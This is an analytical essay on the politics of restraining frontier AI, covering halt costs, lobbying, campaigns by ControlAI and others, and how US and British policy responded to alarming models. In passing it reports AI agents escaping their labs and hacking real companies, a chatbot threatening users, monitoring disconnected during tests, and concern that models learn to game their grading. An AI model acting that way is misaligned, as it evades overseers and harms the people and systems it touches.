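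The table overstates some losses, because builders would find other work and companies would place many of the delayed orders the following year. A ban only on new projects would cost much less, because projects already under construction would continue. But the table leaves out the further losses when people who lose their jobs spend less.

A halt could be worth its cost even at the higher figure, 1.8% of GDP. If a disaster would destroy a year's output, a halt would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that disaster by about two percentage points. It is very uncertain whether a one-year American halt would do that, since companies elsewhere would carry on. But a treasury forecast would include the $140 billion cost and leave out the benefit of avoiding a disaster, so an official who relied on it would advise against the halt whatever the risk.

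### What a government could get back

Barnett lists 15 changes that would take away governments' ability to restrain AI, should they later decide to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are "almost impossible" to undo, and all of them concern knowledge or models: better training methods, new approaches that need much less computing, and the creation or release of models that are catastrophically dangerous or can run without people. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that no government tracks and society's dependence on AI. Four are reversible, including the influence of AI companies.

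Barnett expects dependence on AI to grow as it spreads through the economy, the army and people's private lives, and as investors bet on continued progress. The most visible drawbacks of restraining AI would then grow, even if its risks were greater still. Company influence seems easier to reverse than dependence because an election or a scandal can weaken it within months, but Barnett also thinks it increases dependence. If so, a few years of successful lobbying could have effects that last after the companies lose influence. Greater dependence would make it harder to stop companies from building or releasing a dangerous model.

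These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no measurements to support them. His institute argues for a halt, and the claim that the window is closing helps its case. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and treats this as a reason to act early, but a sceptic could fairly answer that the same reasoning would justify acting early against almost anything.

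His proposals are milder than his diagnosis. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip-making in few places, develop ways to monitor what the chips are used for, and require companies to report dangerous abilities. None of this would stop a data centre. The limit on training he has in mind for later would let people keep using existing models, so it would cost far less than the halt in the table. Investors who had paid for faster progress would still lose money, but hospitals and accountants would keep the tools they already had.

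### Technologies that governments restrained

Restraint doesn't always fail, though Dafoe's argument might suggest it does. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. But hardly anyone stood to make money from human cloning, most cloned embryos died, and no army wanted it.

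By 1971 the US government had spent several hundred million dollars on a supersonic airliner designed by Boeing, and airlines had placed more than 100 orders. Congress still cut off the money after a campaign against the noise, and thousands of workers lost their jobs. In 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The British and French built Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, because few passengers would pay the fares. Trump ordered the ban lifted in 2025, so even a restriction that lasts 50 years may not be permanent.

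Nuclear power is the closest match to AI in the capital and skills it tied up. Austria finished a nuclear power station in the 1970s and never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants in 2010 and closed the last three in 2023. A mature system can therefore shrink. However, rising costs and accidents contributed as much to nuclear power's decline as protest did, and coal, gas and later wind could supply electricity instead.

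President Richard Nixon renounced US biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty that banned them. This was a small sacrifice, since the country had nuclear weapons and biological weapons are hard to aim. Even then, restraint was only partial, because the Soviet Union ran a secret programme.

In each of these cases, restraint meant giving up fairly little, because the technology had a substitute or little competitive value. AI is valuable to both companies and armies. But until someone has trained a model, frontier AI is more like nuclear power than germs, because it needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Restraint also had some success in all these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails.

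### How momentum creates opponents

Hughes borrowed the military term "reverse salient" for the part of a growing system that lags behind and holds up the rest. For AI, that part is now electricity. The Business Times quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the danger of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". A company can simply order chips, but to get land and power it needs the consent of utilities, county boards and neighbours. Local opponents therefore have the most say over the decisions AI depends on most.

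Data centres use about 4.5% of American electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimates the share could reach 9–17% by 2030, according to Financial Express' *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of Americans are extremely or very concerned about the effect on energy prices. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Boston 25 News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers*. The bill would require state regulators to consider, but not to adopt, charging large data centres the full cost of the power plants and lines they need. Even so, hardly any AI bill that a company might dislike has passed either chamber so easily.

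Local opposition has been fiercer. In Vineland, New Jersey, hundreds of residents packed council meetings over a data centre that would supply computing power to Microsoft under a deal worth up to $19 billion. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* reports that the state fined the project $1.1 million for running gas generators without permits. The developers are contesting the fine, and the generators reportedly kept running. In the NBC exit poll in November, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Voters that month passed 40 of the 41 local ballot measures to limit or ban data centres (The Week's *Data centers*), and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has since backed a nationwide moratorium.

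It is less clear how much this helps AI risk policy. Someone who objects to noise and electricity bills may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power station, but that would not make the company's models any safer. The Washington Post's editorial board, quoted in The Week, thinks voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres. Companies can also build in friendlier states. Local limits could still slow the whole industry if enough places adopted them, because good sites with spare power are scarce. But they would slow useful projects as well as dangerous ones.

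On 29 October 2026, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies that become insolvent. It would rule out emergency loans, capital injections and generous exit payments for executives, and would direct help to workers and pensioners, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate. The House text compares AI companies' opaque borrowing with the lending that led to the 2008 financial crisis, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports.

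The resolution affects momentum because investors who expect a rescue will lend more, and at lower interest rates, than those who expect to lose their money. A believable refusal to rescue the industry would make building more expensive now, without any rule about AI. But the resolution is nonbinding, and governments can help an industry in less obvious ways. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill to speed up permits, which the Senate passed in November, amounts to a hidden rescue. "Rescue" is a loose description, since no failing company would get any money, but the bill would make data centres easier to build just as many voters were trying to limit them.

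Refusing a bailout is also much easier before a crash than during one. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down a rescue plan for the banks, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version.

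## How far can argument alone change policy?

Somebody has to persuade a government before it will limit data centres or refuse a bailout. People who worry about AI have written open letters, published research and briefed hundreds of legislators. Many of those legislators now agree with them, but few of the laws the campaigners wanted have passed.

### From argument to law

A politician who hears an argument for a law still has to get through several steps before acting on it.

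| Step | What can supply it |
|---|---|
| Hear the case | Open letters, briefings, news coverage |
| Believe it | Evidence, and warnings from people the politician trusts |
| Rank it above other issues | Pressure from voters, or an event that makes the risk visible |
| Gain by acting, or at least not lose | Votes, donors, support from colleagues in other parties |
| Have the power to act | A majority, jurisdiction over the companies, agreement with other countries |

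Argument mostly affects whether policymakers hear a case and believe it. Suppose a minister has a 90% chance of hearing the case, a 30% chance of believing it, a 10% chance of giving it priority, and a 50% chance each of accepting the political consequences and having the power to act. Multiplying these gives a 0.7% chance of a law. A campaign that raised the chance of belief to 90% would increase this to 2%. Raising the chance of priority to 50% instead would increase it to 3.4%, and doing both would increase it to 10%.

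The numbers are invented, and the steps affect one another, since a minister who really believed there was a risk of extinction would presumably give it more priority. But they show how a campaign can persuade many people but change hardly any laws. Persuasion still matters, because if belief stays at 30%, success at every other step can't lift the chance of a law above 30%.

### Three public appeals

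In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July. But in April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act cited the letter when they called for a world summit on AI.

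In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which committed them to little because the statement named no policy. Eight days later Britain announced the summit that met at Bletchley Park, though the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already met the three company heads before the statement came out. In October President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so whatever the argument had changed in Washington did not outlast Biden's presidency.

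The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such a mix can reassure a politician that supporting a ban would not tie her to one camp. But two months later, Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

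The ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced reached Congress in late September 2026 as one bill in each chamber. The House bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules, and some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. They came 11 months after the statement but only weeks after the public learned that AI agents had hacked real companies, so the statement probably only partly explains them.

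### Briefing the British Parliament

A legislator may never read an open letter. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited, instead briefed British legislators one at a time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. In all but 14, she briefed parliamentarians themselves and not just their staff. Of the people briefed, 42% were members of the House of Commons, 35% sat in the Lords and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

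She asked them to support a short statement that cites the risk of extinction, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and urges the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. Staff and MPs who saw an early draft told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and acknowledge the conflict of interest.

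About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the cause signed after a meeting. That is impressive for a campaign that had about three people briefing politicians in Britain and started with no contacts in Parliament. But there is no comparison group, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the email. The 93 at Westminster are only about 6% of the two Houses.

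The campaign's totals don't show the faster growth that García Martínez says began once she had 40 to 50 signatures. The campaign passed 100 in December 2025, about 13 months after systematic briefings began, or roughly eight signatures a month. It gained about 25 more in the next five months, or five a month. Perhaps the most sympathetic politicians signed first. Supporters may also have become more active even as new ones joined more slowly, since they held two debates in the Lords and began calling publicly for a ban.

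Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a British climate law in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion of support, and the government announced a bill within 18 months. Parliament passed it in 2008. Most politicians already accepted that the climate was changing, so the campaign could concentrate on making them act. By comparison, ControlAI's British supporters have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced between five and ten signatures.

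ControlAI also mostly met backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills the government introduces. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet an industry, and the count leaves out MPs' own meetings, but a minister would still have heard the companies' case far more often than ControlAI's.

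One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain is a good test of how far argument alone can change policy because its government had accepted much of the case before most of these briefings. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computing's *Kicking the can*. According to PoliticsHome, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said the law would make frontier laboratories release their safety data and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

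In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the UK government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on AI. Twenty months later there was still no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the next speech, in May 2026, had no AI bill either.

Several of the later steps seem to have failed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, which made acting look disadvantageous. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham, who was about to become prime minister in the summer of 2026.

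On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time to become law without government support.

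In early December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained the government's reluctance to legislate by saying that companies in the United States and China build the leading models, so no single country could solve the problem with a law. If Britain forced companies to accept independent testing, it might lose access to their models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. This objection is about Britain's limited power over foreign companies, so more evidence of danger would not answer it.

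Reynolds is partly right but may exaggerate. The EU regulates American companies that sell there, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed its code anyway. But Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Britain has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain.

The cross-party Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was unconvinced by the voluntary approach. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of any legal power to examine models, require incident reports or halt a dangerous release. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, gets access to them before release only if companies agree.

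Burnham changed his tone on 30 November. He warned MPs of a "tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. He had just received a letter of warning from the AI Security Institute, and a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attribute the change to both. The measures in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) still include no bill on frontier AI.

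### What experiments on persuasion found

Experiments are useful because stories about campaigns can't show what would have happened without them. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini worked with a confederation of Brazilian local governments to run two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and officials gave up some of their chance of winning a prize to learn the results of policy studies. They then changed their beliefs in line with the results, giving more weight to studies with larger samples.

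The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Hearing the research made municipalities 10 percentage points, or about a third, more likely to be sending such letters one to two years later.

So evidence alone can change policy when officials lack only information, as these mayors did. But reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, few people organise against them, and a mayor can order them without asking anyone. It is much harder for evidence alone to bring about a limit on frontier models, because a legislator who believes the evidence still has to contend with companies, party leaders and foreign rivals.

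Even getting a meeting with policymakers can depend on money. In an experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when the request revealed that the attendees were donors. ControlAI's briefings show that people who haven't donated can get meetings too, at least in Britain.

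Campaigners could instead try to persuade voters. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns typically picked voters at random to receive visits, calls or post, and researchers compared them with voters who received none. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Effects found well before an election usually faded by polling day.

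Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns than in general elections. It also worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign identified voters who would object to it. An advertisement about a candidate's vote against AI safety might therefore change a few votes, but a general election is a poor time to introduce the public to AI risk. The study measured choices between candidates, so it doesn't show how easily people change their minds about AI itself.

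### How doubt becomes delay

Politicians who want to follow the evidence may not be reading the same evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Furnas and colleagues, who compared the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks on each side of American politics. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. Some of that gap is harmless, since two people choosing from millions of papers will seldom pick the same ones. But research that persuades one party may be unknown to the other. García Martínez noticed less of a divide in Britain, where a politician's background mattered more in her meetings than party did.

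Opponents of a rule can exploit this uncertainty. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the American tobacco industry did so. After research linked smoking to lung cancer, company heads met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. They promised in newspaper advertisements to support research, then paid for studies of other possible causes of cancer. A 1969 industry memo read, "Doubt is our product." The companies never had to prove that cigarettes were safe, because legislators had a reason to wait as long as the question looked open. A few scientists who had helped the industry, such as the physicist Frederick Seitz, later disputed the evidence on global warming.

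In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) see a similar danger in demands for more evidence about AI. They print a 1965 statement on tobacco, a 1990 argument against climate action and part of a 2024 letter against SB 1047 side by side and invite readers to guess which is which. They also point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note added later disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

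The quotations prove little, because an honest sceptic and a paid one can use the same words. AI also differs from tobacco in important ways. By the 1950s there was strong statistical evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco companies concealed what they knew. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophe, and the leaders of several AI companies have publicised the danger themselves.

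Casper and colleagues make a better argument, that evidence is missing partly because companies choose not to disclose it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. There is also no data on unprecedented disasters before they happen. If legislators refuse to require disclosure because they lack evidence, they may never get it.

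### When waiting is right

Asking for evidence before acting is often sensible. In 1976, after a flu outbreak at an army base, the US government feared a deadly epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and several hundred people developed a paralysing illness that investigators linked to the vaccine.

Whether legislators should wait before passing a rule depends on what they would learn by waiting. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion, and there is a one-in-five chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule would prevent a $100 billion disaster. Suppose also that legislators who wait will pass the rule only if a study proves the danger.

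| Choice | Average gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | $10 billion |
| Wait for a study that is certain to settle the question | $18 billion |
| Wait for a study with a one-in-four chance of settling it | $4.5 billion |
| Wait, but first pass a $1 billion disclosure duty that raises the chance to three in four | $12.5 billion |

Waiting for a study is best if the study will be conclusive, because four times out of five the country avoids paying for a useless rule. If the companies hold the data and the study will probably be inconclusive, waiting is worse than acting. An opponent of the rule therefore only needs to keep the scientific argument unsettled, not win it. Disclosing the data restores much of the value of waiting, but only if no disaster happens in the meantime. If a real danger had a one-in-four chance of striking before the study ended, the disclosure option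 would be worth about $9 billion, less than passing the rule at once.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. A licence or a halt would count as highly committal, but a duty to report accidents would not. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules like the reporting duty, which bring evidence to light.

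### Perhaps the experts simply disagree

Another explanation for the lack of strict laws is that the case for drastic action has failed to convince many people who understand AI well, and politicians know this. This explanation does not depend on lobbying, donations or deliberate efforts to spread doubt.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that slow adaptation by people and organisations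 will limit the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI can soon automate AI research, which could greatly speed up progress. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so their view could change within months.

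The two sides also disagree about where the danger lies. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives society time to prepare for AI's effects there. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes from the lab that built it, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale. If Christiano is right about what training teaches models, the bottlenecks that reassure Kapoor and colleagues may come too late to help.

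A politician with no technical training can't settle how dangerous AI is, and the experts closest to government don't claim to have settled it either. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That uncertainty is not reassuring. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was about 5%. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and the survey predates three years of rapid progress. Still, few governments would ignore a 5% chance of such an outcome from any other source.

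Expert disagreement is a good explanation for why there has been no halt, which would impose large, certain costs to prevent a harm whose likelihood is in dispute. It also fits California and New York, which passed disclosure requirements but not bans on risky releases. It is a poor explanation for why Britain has not passed even disclosure requirements. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of AI that can automate its own development, and Christiano is unlikely to object. Burnham has asked developers to report incidents quickly, but British law still doesn't require them to.

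## What has changed AI policy despite this resistance?

The scare that changed Andy Burnham's tone has not yet changed British law. A similar scare had a much greater effect on policy in the United States. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing AI rules, but in 2026 it began vetting new models and forced a leading company to withdraw its two best.

### Why most disasters change nothing

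The usual explanation of such reversals comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over four years, he interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy about which subjects they took seriously and why. He concluded that three things develop largely independently of one another. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work up proposals, often years before anyone wants them. Elections, public mood and changes of staff determine whether leaders are willing to act. Policy changes when somebody connects a problem, a proposal and the political will to act during a short "policy window", which closes once news coverage fades or officials feel they have done enough.

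Policy windows are easier to identify afterwards than to predict, because the best evidence of political will is usually that a policy passed. The theory's more useful claim is that an alarming event does not change policy by itself.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies such events by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does or could do harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Officials and lobbyists therefore can't settle the matter before the public hears of it. Earthquakes led to more serious debate in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised around earthquake policy and hurricanes had no comparable group. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock over liability for spills,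 because Congress already had bills on the subject.

A ready bill and a horrified public may not be enough to change the law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate voted 54–46 for them, but the measure failed because it needed 60 votes.

### The model that frightened the Treasury

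In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software security flaws, and gave only selected organisations access to it. Three days after the model came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, seldom dealt with AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's worries.

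Banks are a small group with a great deal to lose, so in Olson's terms the potential victims were unusually concentrated. Banks also had a cabinet member whose job included listening to them. Few other AI risks have threatened such a powerful industry so directly.

A proposal was also available. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, already tested some models by agreement with their makers. On 5 May the department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to these agreements, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The next day Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, said companies might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

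Political will was weak. Wiles publicly rebuked Hassett, and the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought over who would test the models. Officials settled on a voluntary scheme that let companies submit models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured it. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony when executives were already travelling to it.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, had indicated to officials that he would not object to the order. He then phoned Trump to warn that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both build competing models, also called. On the other side, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon,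 had just asked Trump to test and approve powerful models before release.

An executive order avoids the veto points in Congress, which makes it easier both to issue and to stop. Opponents of this order had to persuade only the president.

### The June order and the withdrawal

Trump signed a weaker version of the May draft order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a covered model with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that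 the draft was also voluntary, so the main changes were the shorter window and the added clause. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* presents the result as evidence that the administration felt it had to do something but had little desire to regulate.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available sister model of Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

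*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal basis. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had used these rules to control access to an AI model before. It is far from clear that they cover someone who only uses a model over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

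The two sides disagree about the cause. Sacks says that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that found a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. The department gave no technical details in its letter, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

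The feud over the Pentagon contract makes the episode weaker evidence that fear of AI overcame resistance to rules. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action as vindication of his own ban. Bessent's alarm about banks is better evidence, since he had no such quarrel with Anthropic and was helping to restore contact with it.

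The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, in return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the department also reserved the right to reconsider.

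### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in an October 2026 article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto...* He gives his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No statute requires a company to get permission, but the government in effect decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. Every company has also seen what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved the full launch.

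People with very different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the system as "involuntary" preapproval. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the executive does not have to meet a published threshold or explain itself. Cato also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on the subject, who has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

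The phrase accurately describes the pressure on companies but overstates how much the system covers. Under an ordinary licensing law, all developers would apply under the same published rules and could appeal a refusal. Participation in this system is still formally voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

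The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. In early November it was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies that have joined may still share their models with foreign governments, which matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing the hacking tests could help hackers or companies that want to game them. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and publish a simpler measure that developers could use to see whether they face a review.

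### Two more alarms

The AI agent escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July fit Birkland's definition better than Mythos did, because they were actual events that the public soon heard about. Meta later reported a similar incident. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking how it monitored its agents, citing a report that monitoring had been disconnected during some earlier tests. Trump had just complained that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

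The White House's main response was the voluntary accord of 29 September, in which companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack other systems, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The accord does not specify who chooses the outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. The bills in Congress stalled. Bodies that already had legal powers went further. The European Commission questioned both companies under the AI Act, and the US Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI.

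The third warning stayed private for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption in general use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

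On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, and the next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others backed the call, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). It is less certain that there has been a pause. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, does not announce one. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued against slowing such research at all, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

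This is probably the closest the US government has come to asking for a halt on a line of AI research, and voters had no part in it. Because officials heard the news before the public did, they could act without a bill or a hearing, and nobody outside the government and the companies could check whether the companies complied.

### Three industries that lost

Older industries with more experience of politics have also lost, for different reasons.

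Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years on a bill to regulate the drug industry, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had severely weakened it. In July *The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, photographs of affected babies spread, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a stronger law. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it, whereas before they could sell it if the FDA did not object. The scandal helped the parts of Kefauver's bill that seemed to address it, but he had mainly wanted lower prices, and his provisions on patents did not survive.

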